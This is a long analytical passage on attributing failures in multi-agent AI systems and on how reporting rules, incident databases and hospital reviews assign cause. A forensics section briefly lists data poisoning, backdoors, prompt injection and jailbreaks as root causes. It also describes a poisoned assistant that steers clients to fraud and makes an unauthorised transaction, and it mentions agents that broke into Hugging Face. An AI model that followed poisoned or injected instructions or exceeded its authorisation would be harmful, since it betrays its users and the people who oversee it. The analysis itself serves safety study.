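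Three annotators spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs in three rounds, or about 27 minutes per log. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues charted how often the annotators disagreed but gave no figures in the text, so the share of uncertain labels is the clearest sign of how hard the labelling was.

The labels rest on expert judgement, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The annotators did not rerun the tasks with a step corrected. The guidelines also fit the definition imperfectly, because annotators had to pick the "most serious" mistake, which need not be the earliest, and always name one agent.

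Annotators must label each failure with an agent and a step in the log, so they can't attribute it to a missing component. If the shop's team had had no verifier, the annotators would still have named the planner, and the label would not have shown that the planner's work went unchecked.

### How accurate the methods are

In 2025, the best automated method that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the step at fault in 14.2%. Two methods from 2026 do much better: CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues describe in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, and EMFA, from Liao and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when a method is not given the correct answer to the agents' task, as is usual outside a benchmark.

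| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, algorithm's teams | Step, algorithm's teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt with the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Agent accuracy is easier to achieve than step accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. A developer who knows only that the planner made a mistake still has to find the step where it happened.

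EMFA's lead over CHIEF is small. On the hand-designed team's logs, it is 3.45 percentage points, or two of 58 logs. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and worse results with three newer open-weight models, so a newer model does not automatically help.

Methods can do better if they see the correct answer. With it, CHIEF finds the right step in 52% of the logs from the algorithm's teams. But GPT-5.5 reached 51.6% on the same logs without any special method, according to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026). On the hand-designed team's logs, the highest published score is 41.4%, from FAMAS, which replays each task repeatedly.

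Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that each failure has one correct step. Models did the task well in its tests when several perspectives on each failure were accepted and each model's answer was sampled several times. In the shop's failure, a method that named the verifier would score zero against a single label, even though it had found a useful place to intervene.

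### Tracing an error through a causal graph

CHIEF uses an AI model to turn the log into a graph, and then works backwards from the failure:

1. It divides the log into subtasks. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and got back, and it links each step to the later steps that used its output.
2. It writes a description of success for each subtask, including the evidence the agents needed and the criteria for accepting the result.
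3. Starting from the last subtask, it compares these descriptions with what happened. It narrows the search from suspect subtasks to suspect agents, and then to suspect steps.
4. It checks whether each suspect step had good inputs. If so, the error began there. If not, CHIEF follows the links back to the point where good information first became bad.
5. It drops any error that a later step corrected.

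In the shop's log, the coder's program looks wrong because it uses 3 May. But the coder's input was already wrong, so CHIEF would follow the link back to the planner, which had received the right date.

Agents that get stuck in a loop need a different test. If the planner keeps giving the same command despite error messages, CHIEF holds the planner responsible. If the planner tries new approaches but the agent carrying them out keeps failing, CHIEF holds that agent responsible.

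CHIEF's final step screens out harmless errors. Suppose the planner wrote 3 May instead of 3 March, the coder noticed and corrected the date, and the program then emailed the wrong mailing list. CHIEF correctly excludes the planner's error because it did not cause that failure. However, the planner still misreads dates, and the coder may not notice next time. A developer who kept only the final label would have no record of the planner's error.

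Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a run in which the agents' answer broke the task's limit of a five-minute walk. They ask whether the failure began at step 14, with an omission by the coordinating agent, or at step 16, when the web-browsing agent overlooked the limit. The but-for test may not settle this, since either agent might have prevented the failure. EMFA handles such ties with what Liao and colleagues call responsibility-boundary principles, which, for example, distinguish the author of a plan from the agent that carries it out. These are norms about who was supposed to do what, much like the ones people use to choose between a driver and a braking system.

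Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with eight baselines on Who&When. Without access to the answers, its step accuracy was only about 1.3 points above the strongest of these on each set of logs, although that baseline required its developers to train a specialised model and CHIEF did not. They also removed parts of CHIEF to see what each contributed, this time with the answers available:

| Version | Step accuracy, hand-designed team | Step accuracy, algorithm's teams |
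|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no graph | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Graph only | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Graph and backward search | 22.4% | 34.1% |
| Full method | 29.3% | 52.0% |

The last row adds the causal checks in steps 4 and 5, which seem to help a good deal. Wang and colleagues did not test the screening of corrected errors separately, so its share of the gain is unknown. They also warn that CHIEF looks for a single root cause and may not work when many small deviations cause a run to fail.

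### Searching the log again

Most Who&When logs are short enough for a model to read in one go, but real failures can leave much longer records. Raj and colleagues mention the Hugging Face break-in, after which investigators worked through more than 70,000 messages and files. They argue that an AI model judging a long record tends to settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of the evidence unread.

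Their method, Continual Search, takes four turns. In the first, the judge examines the record and gives an answer. In the second, the researchers tell it to treat that answer as untested and go through the record again. The instructions for the last two turns depend on the benchmark. If the record consists of many separate pieces, the judge gets a list of those it has not opened and must read them all. If the record is one short log and the answer is a single step, the judge must decide whether a later step fixed each candidate and whether "an unbroken causal path" still leads from that candidate to the failure. As a control, the researchers simply asked the same judge to reconsider and recheck its answer.

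They tested this on four existing benchmarks and a new one, MegaRCA-Mix, which has 50 failed runs. A typical record in MegaRCA-Mix contains 286,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Each benchmark has its own 0-to-1 scoring system, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Typical length (tokens) | Opus 4.8, first answer | Opus 4.8, after search | GPT-5.5, first answer | GPT-5.5, after search |
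|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.429 | 0.494 |
| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| AgentRx | 29 | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.241 |
| Who&When (algorithm's teams) | 126 | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.516 | 0.437 |

Searching again helped on the three benchmarks with long records and hurt on the two with short ones. On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 barely improved when the researchers only asked it to reconsider, reaching 0.479. GPT-5.5 gained just as much from reconsidering as from searching, so it is less certain that the search itself helped that model.

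The question about causal paths appeared only in the two benchmarks where scores fell, so the gains came from reading more evidence rather than from asking about causation. The question may not have caused the drop, however, because the judge had already read nearly all of the short logs in those benchmarks, and Raj and colleagues think that repeated prompting pushed it to abandon correct answers.

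The instructions for the last two turns also favor early causes. On every benchmark except TRAIL, which asks for a full list of errors, the judge may change its answer only to something that happened earlier, and it must support the change with an exact quotation. For example, a judge that had chosen the planner by the end of the second turn could not switch to the verifier, which acts later.

Reading more of the evidence can also lead a judge to clear an agent it first blamed. In one run, an agent had to wait for a reply that never came. After two turns, the judge blamed the agent for giving up after about three seconds. The judge then opened a configuration file and a console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the test environment had sent nothing. It then blamed the environment instead.

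On its first pass through MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of the failures caused by defects in the tests. After another turn it found 50%, with no false alarms. *Verifying the Verifiers* found the opposite error in weaker models used as judges, which blamed the task too often and constructed plausible defences of the agent. The paper's best system, which could run code and tests, agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

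### When nobody assigned the check

A method for finding the decisive step still needs an account of what each agent was supposed to do. Jarmak (2026) proposes a rule for this in a chapter on failure analysis in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Under this rule, a verifier that was never told to make a particular check is not responsible for a mistake just because it could have spotted it. A release gate (a final control before work goes out) is responsible for missing the mistake if its declared duties include that check.

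In Jarmak's example, which resembles the shop's, a planner chooses an obsolete software interface, a coder implements it as planned, and a verifier reports that the parts do not work together. The planner is the leading candidate for responsibility, provided that it could have found the current interface and that no later step was meant to check its choice. If the system gave the planner out-of-date documentation, responsibility may lie with that step instead.

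The rule guards against hindsight bias. Without it, evaluators could blame a verifier for nearly every failure, because some additional check might have helped. The rule also keeps them from confusing the component that reveals an error with the one that made it. And it requires developers to write down what each component must do, so later investigators can rely on those requirements rather than their own expectations.

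Jarmak's rule is less useful for deciding what to build next. If the shop's developer had told the verifier only to confirm that the program ran, the verifier did nothing wrong under the rule, which seems fair. The evaluator then names the planner as the cause and stops investigating. But a person decided what the verifier would check, probably weeks before the run, and the log doesn't include that decision. If nobody records that the team had no date check, the next wrong date will get through the same way.

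The rule could even reward a developer for assigning fewer checks, much as a car manufacturer could escape blame by promising less.

Jarmak's chapter provides some protection against this. It lists 13 boundaries where a failure can enter a system. One of them, "verifier adequacy", covers a check that ran cleanly but could not detect the defect, which describes the shop's verifier well. Jarmak also warns that blaming an agent can misdirect the repair when the defect came through a "verifier gap", and wants evaluators to preserve the whole chain of events. Under Jarmak's approach, evaluators may leave the cause unresolved, which the Who&When guidelines do not allow.

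But Jarmak also recommends counting each failure under one primary label, the first upstream failure. The shop's case would then count as a planning error, and the missing check would be recorded only as a secondary tag. Jarmak tells developers to weigh consequences and repair costs as well as the counts. But unless they also counted the secondary tags, a gap that let through ten different agents' mistakes would never appear as one problem.

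### Do the labels lead to better repairs?

High accuracy on Who&When means agreeing with three annotators about which step caused a past failure. A developer cares more about whether a repair makes the agents succeed on new tasks. Most tests of repairs do not measure this, because they rerun the task that failed.

- In *CausalFlow* (2026), researchers replaced suspect steps and reran what followed. They turned 42.7% of failed runs into successes with small repairs, across more than 3,000 problems in four fields.
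- In *Fine-MFA* (2026), agents resume a failed task just before the labelled error, with more or less detailed feedback about what went wrong.
- In *RESKILL* (2026), the system revises an agent's written skills after a failure and then tries the same task again.
- Jarmak reports that Ma and colleagues (2025) raised task success by an average of 22.4% with fixes based on their attributions. They tested the fixes on the benchmarks that had supplied the failures.

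These tests show that a diagnosis can be useful, and *LEAF* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, supports this. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 recovered better when they were told the measured error. *LEAF* concluded that frontier models could usually carry out the repair once they knew the cause. Weaker models often failed at the repair as well as the diagnosis.

Reruns have a problem of their own, which is that AI agents behave differently each time. A failed run may succeed on a second attempt with nothing corrected. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore measure a repair by its net gain:

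**net gain = P(success with the new action) − P(success with the original action)**

Evaluators estimate the probability of success with the original action and with the corrected one by running the rest of the task several times from each. In one set of customer-service tasks, half of the reruns with the original action succeeded, so a single success after correcting a step would be very little evidence that the correction helped.

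Their results also count against always repairing the earliest step. In a simulated household, they compared repairs at three points in each of 30 failed runs. The best action almost always came from a planning program that knew the location of every object. Applying the program's action at the earliest of the three points gave a success rate 14 percentage points lower than using the agent's own reruns to choose the point. The best place to intervene depended on what the agent would do afterwards. Reruns with a larger model led to the same choice of point as the agent's own reruns in only 32% of cases, while two halves of the agent's own reruns agreed in 62%.

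An AI judge that read only the log did much worse, losing 53 points, partly because the log did not show what was inside closed containers. Even after the researchers told it what was inside, the judge found the best point in fewer than half the runs.

Liao and Liang also came closest to testing new tasks. They trained a small model on 558 repairs from one set of household episodes, then had it continue from points in failed runs that were not in the training set. The original model succeeded 12% of the time. Two trained versions reached 46% and 36%. Two more reached 31% and 21% after training without the planning program's suggestions.

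That is a large improvement, but it does not show that naming the responsible step helps. Liao and Liang chose the repairs by rerunning the agent rather than by assigning blame, and half of the training examples came from successful runs. The new tasks came from the same simulated household. Similar training on the customer-service tasks produced no measurable change.

None of these experiments compares repairing the earliest error with making the cheapest dependable fix. A developer could make that comparison for the shop by building one version with a better planner and another with a date check, spending the same amount on each, and running both on several hundred new requests.

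## Which events do reporting rules and databases count as caused by AI?

Methods for finding the faulty step in an AI agent's work start from a run that somebody has saved and marked as a failure. Regulators who study harm outside the laboratory also depend on somebody, usually the company that made the system, to judge whether an event belongs in a report or a database, often within days and before anyone has investigated. Under many rules, the answer depends on whether AI caused the harm. If the company decides that AI was not the cause, an investigator may never hear of the event.

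### Harm to which an AI system "leads"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest of the common definitions. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition is not binding, and each country can choose which incidents to address.

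In the OECD's definition, "use" includes uses the developer never intended, and misuse, whether deliberate or not. A system that worked as designed can therefore be part of an incident, even if the user ignored the manufacturer's instructions. "Indirectly" can include cases where a person's mistake comes between the system and the harm, but the OECD does not specify how indirect the link may be. If a navigation app sends a man on a slow route and he hits a cyclist while hurrying to make up the time, the app passes the but-for test, though few people would want the crash in a database of AI incidents.

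Perset and Aranda also define an AI hazard, an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards, and hazards can lie in a system's design, training or operating context. A design gap can therefore qualify before it has hurt anyone, or after a crash in which it played no part. This makes the category especially useful for recording gaps that statements of cause leave out. However, some feature of almost any AI system could meet the "plausibly" standard, so a regulator that made hazards reportable would need a narrower threshold.

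### A causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, similarly defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain grave harms, such as a death. Unlike the OECD's definition, the Act's definition does not mention use. A system that stayed silent because its engineers designed it to has not malfunctioned, so a company could argue that there was no incident "of" the system.

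The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, to report a serious incident to the national authorities. The provider must do so immediately after it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadlines vary with the harm:

- **Most serious incidents:** 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident.
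- **A death:** 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship.
- **A serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law:** two days.

This is a low standard of proof, and the first report may be incomplete. A provider doesn't have to settle whether an omission was a cause before reporting. But the provider applies the test to its own product, and the 15-day limit constrains it less than it appears to. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A company that sincerely blames the user could conclude that no serious incident occurred. An authority could reply that knowing the facts is enough to start the period, and the article's wording doesn't establish which reading is right.

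Reporting an incident triggers an investigation. The provider must examine the incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. These requirements don't apply to an event that fails the initial causal test.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the draft clarifies what makes an incident "serious" and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission took comments until 7 November and planned a final version that would apply from 2 August 2026, the original start date for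 Article 73.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before December 2027.

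### Was the automation on?

American car safety regulators avoid most of these difficulties by asking about timing instead of causation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, applies to named manufacturers and operators. They must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash had at least one of these results:

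- somebody died;
- somebody went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles involved.

The company has five days to report a crash after receiving notice of it. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if unverified. For cars whose systems do all the driving, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and send monthly reports on some crashes that only damaged property. Earlier versions of the order required reports of tow-aways for Level 2 cars too.

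NHTSA defended this approach in May 2026, when it asked for permission to keep collecting the reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency explained that it wanted a "broad and objective" definition of a crash so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements. The 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is in control. A system that disengages five seconds before impact still counts as engaged, as does one that did not switch on when the driver tried to activate it.

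The order applies a causal test in only one case, when a car touches nothing. That car counts as involved in a crash only if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's collision, for example by braking suddenly. An allegation is enough, so the manufacturer can't keep the crash out of the database by disputing the cause.

A timing rule also collects crashes that the automation played no part in. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, complained on behalf of a small company that the definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. That is true, but the burden is modest. NHTSA estimates that an average report takes two hours of staff time. The agency's own staff can discard irrelevant reports, but they cannot review a crash that a company did not report because it blamed the driver.

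### One crash under three tests

In a variation on the invented crash, the woman's car has a collision warning that uses AI to recognise vehicles. It stays silent because its engineers did not design it to detect stopped cars at a driving speed of 70 miles per hour. She looks up late, panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake, and the other driver dies. If the system had warned her, she would have had time to correct her mistake.

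The first row of the table shows how the three tests apply to this crash, and the other rows change one or more of the facts. EU law regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle legislation, so the EU column applies Article 73's wording as if it covered her car.

| What happened | OECD definition | EU wording | NHTSA's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 is on, the warning is silent, she presses the wrong pedal, and the other driver dies | Incident, if the silence indirectly led to the death; otherwise a hazard | Report if the manufacturer finds or suspects a causal link | Report |
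| The same, but she switched Level 2 off a minute earlier | The same | The same | No report |
| Level 2 is on and the warning is silent, but she swerves in time and hits nothing | Hazard | No report | No report |
| Level 2 is on in a traffic queue, and a drunk driver hits her from behind, setting off an airbag | Neither | No report | Report |

In the first row, the driver's mistake with the pedal should not excuse the manufacturer under the EU's wording, because "indirectly" covers harm that also required a human error. The manufacturer has a better argument, which is that nobody designed the warning to go off in this situation, so there was no causal link to report. The OECD's hazard category would still include the silent warning, and NHTSA would receive the report whether or not the manufacturer's argument is right.

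NHTSA's test performs worst in the second row. The warning failed in the same way and the same man died, but the order doesn't cover the crash because it applies only when the partial automation was engaged. If a manufacturer's warning and braking systems kept missing stopped cars while people drove by hand, the order would not require it to report the resulting crashes. The manufacturer would still have to tell NHTSA about a safety defect once it had identified one, and drivers could complain to the agency.

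The third row describes the most useful kind of event for prevention, because it reveals the gap without anyone dying. Only the OECD's definition includes it, and nobody is required to report under that definition. Some commenters proposed broader reporting to NHTSA, but the agency declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies. A near miss also leaves fewer traces than a crash, so many manufacturers could not report one even if they had to.

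### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

A rule based on timing still depends on the manufacturer knowing about a crash. The NTSB examined NHTSA's database for its 2026 report on the two Ford crashes and found very large differences between companies.

| Manufacturer | Level 2 crashes reported, July 2021 to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| The next highest | 99 |
| The third highest | 60 |
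| Eight others | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine others | Fewer than 10 each |

Tesla accounted for about 85% of the total. It learned of 83% of its crashes through telematics, the data that cars send wirelessly to the manufacturer. Most other manufacturers also sell large numbers of cars with this kind of automation. In a study of 2023 models from nine manufacturers, not including Tesla, 54% of the cars could keep themselves centred in a lane, and such cars also have adaptive cruise control. The NTSB thought differences between the systems might explain some of the gap in reports, but that the gap was too large for them to explain all of it.

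Without suitable telematics, Ford learned of most of the crashes it reported from other sources. It submitted 17 reports up to May 2024, including those on the two fatal crashes. For seven of them, the information came from drivers or their representatives. Only one came from telematics, and it concerned a system that Ford was still testing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an online forum, nearly two weeks after it happened. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB's investigators contacted it. Without the post and the investigation, the two crashes, which killed three people, might have stayed out of the database.

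The Board concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes or the factors that contribute to them. A company can leave crashes unreported without breaking the rule, because it has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for a late report, but not for failing to build a system that would have alerted it to the crash. A manufacturer that collects less data will therefore tend to look safer, which gives manufacturers an incentive to collect less.

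Missing reports distort comparisons between systems as well as the total crash count. Counting crashes by manufacturer could make Tesla's system look by far the most dangerous, partly because Tesla's cars are better at sending crash data back to the company. NHTSA also does not collect the miles driven with each system, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the database. The agency describes the order as an early warning system and acknowledges that the data do not support like-for-like comparisons.

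A manufacturer that hears of a crash must still find out whether the automation was on. The NTSB and the local police could not have established this for either Ford without the company's help. American rules do not require cars to record it. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of all their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which would in effect be enough to answer NHTSA's question.

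Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amended order for doing little about underreporting. NHTSA replies in part that it also checks police reports, news coverage and complaints. It now expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year, and considers this consistent with what it has received under the new rules. If so, reporting has risen steeply, since the NTSB's figures imply only about 2,900 reports in the first four and a half years. Such a rise would improve the database, but the total alone can't show whether manufacturers other than Tesla are finding more of their crashes.

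### How a list of causes steers the analyst

Once an event is in a database, somebody has to give it a cause, and often chooses from a list. The AI Incident Database collects news reports and other public accounts of harm involving AI. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed a way of classifying its entries even though outsiders seldom know exactly what went wrong. Annotators work in three stages:

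1. They label the system's goal, such as translation, which is usually obvious from the reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use them, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology the system probably used.
3. They use all of this to infer the technical causes of the failure. One example is concept drift, in which the world changes until a model's training no longer fits it.

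Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential", so they can record a possible cause without overstating thin evidence. Just over half of the labels were "potential" in the first 41 incidents, which made up about 12% of the database at the time. The scheme also allows several causes per incident, and these 41 incidents averaged 3.78 causes each.

But every cause on the list of failure causes is technical. Pittaras and McGregor work through an example from 2017, when Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the original. An annotator can use the list to record several possible faults in the translation model, but not the police's failure to check the original post, which would have been much easier to fix.

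Annotators could keep repeating the omission, because they consult the labels on similar past incidents before choosing new ones. Lundberg and colleagues found that accident manuals have a similar effect. Pittaras and McGregor recognise the problem. They started with annotators who were researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety, and planned to add other perspectives because incidents usually have many kinds of cause and safe systems also need good organisational processes.

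Security researchers have produced a very different list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a method for investigating AI systems after an incident, with findings that could withstand a challenge in court. Their possible root causes are:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data;
- a backdoor hidden in the model;
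- prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hostile instructions;
- poisoning of the documents that the model looks things up in;
- a jailbreak, in which a user talks the model out of its restrictions;
- tampering with the supply chain, or substitution of a different model;
- model drift.

All of these except drift are normally attacks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the null hypothesis that a "faithfully functioning model" produced a harmful output without any attack. Investigators keep this explanation unless the evidence rules it out. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps them from assuming that an attacker caused every failure.

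The list divides attacks into six kinds but puts nearly everything else in one category. An ambiguous instruction, a missing confirmation step and an overconfident model would all go in that category, although each needs a different fix. As far as anyone has reported, no outsider had poisoned or hijacked the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. An investigator using this list might rule out an attack and stop there, without learning about the impossible tasks or the missing monitors.

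In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Early on, they list a weakness in the assistant's authorisation controls among the plausible causes, but their root-cause categories don't include one for such weaknesses. The firm's investigation then finds that the recorded policy checks "executed as configured", and the final report gives poisoned training data as the cause. But the checks still let the unauthorised transaction through. An engineer would want to fix them as well as the data, because the next harmful instruction might come from somewhere else.

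The method is presented as a first scaffold, not yet tested on a body of real investigations. The AI Incident Database's scheme was also at an early stage in 2022. Neither comes with evidence that its labels changed what anyone repaired, so the idea that labels steer repairs is a reasonable inference from how the lists work.

### Device problems and use problems

Medicine has a larger set of reports that analysts have searched for both human and technical problems. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and the regulations explicitly count inadequate design and user error among the possible causes. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 reports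 from 2015 to 2021 that involved devices using machine learning.

Only 16% of the reports described actual harm to a patient. Another 66% described hazards that could have caused harm, and 4% were near misses. A database limited to actual harm would have excluded most of these reports.

Lyell and colleagues classified 93% of the events as problems with the device and 7%, or about 19 events, as problems with how people used it. The most common contributor, in 82% of events, was the data going into the device, such as a poor image, rather than the algorithm that processed it. But use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm. Based on the rounded figures, harm occurred in roughly half of the use problems and an eighth of the device problems.

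A developer who prioritized by number of reports would therefore work on data input, while one who prioritized by risk of harm per event would study how doctors and patients use the device. Both rankings are incomplete. Device problems were so much more common that they still accounted for about three-quarters of the harmful events. The higher risk from use problems may also partly reflect how events are reported, because a device can log its own faults, while a doctor's misunderstanding may go unnoticed until it hurts someone.

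Classifying events as either device problems or use problems can also hide a design gap. If a nurse trusts a result because the device gave no sign that the image was too poor to analyse, an analyst could reasonably classify the event as a use problem. An engineer who searched only the device problems would then miss this evidence that the device lacks a warning.

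## Does calling something a cause change whether it gets fixed?

Calling something a cause makes little practical difference unless the label changes what somebody recommends, an organisation acts on the recommendation, and the action makes further harm less likely. Even if an engineer never sees a report because somebody filed it as a use problem, she might still fix the device for another reason, such as a customer's complaint. Hospitals, railways and building firms have investigated far more accidents than AI companies have, so most of the useful evidence comes from them.

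### One dropped tool, three reports

*Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) is one of the most direct tests of whether the way an accident is written up changes the remedy. The researchers gave 93 engineers, construction managers, safety advisers and other staff from three companies a report on a real accident and asked each for three corrective actions. A fitter working on a scaffold had knocked a tool off a bolt, and the tool fell 16 metres without hurting anyone. Nobody had tied it on or put down mats to catch it, although the crew's risk assessment called for both.

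Each participant received one of three versions of an accident report at random. The first was the original, which concentrated on the workers' errors. Heraghty wrote the other two for the experiment. One described the strengths and weaknesses of factors such as the briefing, the equipment and the workplace. The other gave the workers' accounts in their own words and listed the constraints they had faced as contributing factors. Each version received about 100 responses.

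| Type of response | Original report | Report on the system | Workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the people involved | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Changes to the physical workplace | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Changes to the practices that led to the accident | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Changes to other practices, such as safety talks and site coordination | 32 | 28 | 50 |

Four responses asked for punishment, all from readers of the original report, and one of them called for the "immediate dismissal" of the mechanical crew. The difference between the versions is large, but more than half of the 27 responses aimed at people said what somebody should have done, such as "workers should have used the tool lanyards", rather than proposing anything for the future. Most readers of the original report still suggested changes to the system.

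The workers' accounts led to the least blame, but also to the fewest changes to the physical workplace. Their readers mostly wanted better talks, coordination and management of skills. So a report can shift attention away from the worker without getting the equipment improved, and a kinder account of a driver may not lead to a better braking system.

The experiment can't show what the word "cause" does by itself, because the versions also differed in their facts. The original report did mention that the fitter needed the extra tool only because the stores, for commercial reasons, had no larger wrench, but it left out other background that the new versions included. Heraghty and colleagues accept that this background may have influenced readers as much as the style did. They also note that people may respond differently in an experiment, away from the politics of their own workplace.

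Two other experiments come closer to changing only the words. Heraghty and colleagues describe one by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, in which participants read about a surge of crime in an invented city. They were more likely to propose enforcement when the description called crime a "beast", and leaned towards social reform when it called crime a "virus". Gizmodo reported on an experiment with news stories about a driver who killed a pedestrian. Participants were far more likely to blame the pedestrian when the story said a car had struck a pedestrian in dark clothing than when it said a driver had struck a pedestrian.

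Wording can therefore shift what readers first think of doing, or at least whom they blame. Carro and Lagnado's experiments with stories about AI measured ratings of cause and blame, so they do not show whether participants would have repaired different things. An engineer deciding on a repair also has more information than one short text.

### What hospitals recommend

Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has required them to carry out a root cause analysis after the most serious kinds of harm to patients. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined all 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. Typically, six to eight staff, including leaders from the departments involved, met once or twice for each analysis.

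Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The best remedy is to remove the hazard by design, followed by adding a physical guard, then giving a warning. In the invented crash, the manufacturer could remove much of the hazard by limiting the automation to speeds at which its sensors recognise stopped cars. Improving AEB would count as a guard, and adding a paragraph to the manual would count as a warning.

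The hospital's teams proposed 499 remedies in 106 of the 302 analyses. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 731, but its percentages match 499.) Training made up 20% of them and reminders about existing policy another 15%. Changes to the physical surroundings made up 4.8% and changes to computer systems 4.6%. A further 20% were changes to how staff did the work, such as a written procedure for deciding whether a patient was stable enough to move. Some of these also relied on training.

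Australian hospitals did little better. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the state of Victoria, using criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the analyses, the team made no strong recommendation. The most common recommendations were again training and changes to policies, guidelines or documents.

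Weak remedies are normal in hospitals, but these percentages don't show that causal labels produced them, because they don't link each remedy to the cause it was meant to address. A few of the New York cases suggest a possible link. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that the policy on counting sponges was "effective as written" and that human error was a factor. It recommended re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. In another case, the count was wrong and staff took an X-ray to look for the missing sponge, but the image did not cover the whole abdomen. That team asked surgeons and radiologists to agree on which area to image. The more specific cause led to a more specific remedy, although neither team redesigned anything.

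The analyses that led to no remedy give the strongest support for the claim about labels. Each team had to choose one of four final verdicts, one of which was "standard of care met, no action needed". Teams proposed nothing in 196 cases, nearly two-thirds of the total, apparently because they had chosen that verdict. This reasoning resembles the car manufacturer's argument that its AEB worked as designed, since both treat meeting the standard as a reason to change nothing. But teams could also find that the standard was met "with room for improvement". Those that chose "no action needed" may have already decided that nothing was worth changing, in which case the label didn't cause their decision.

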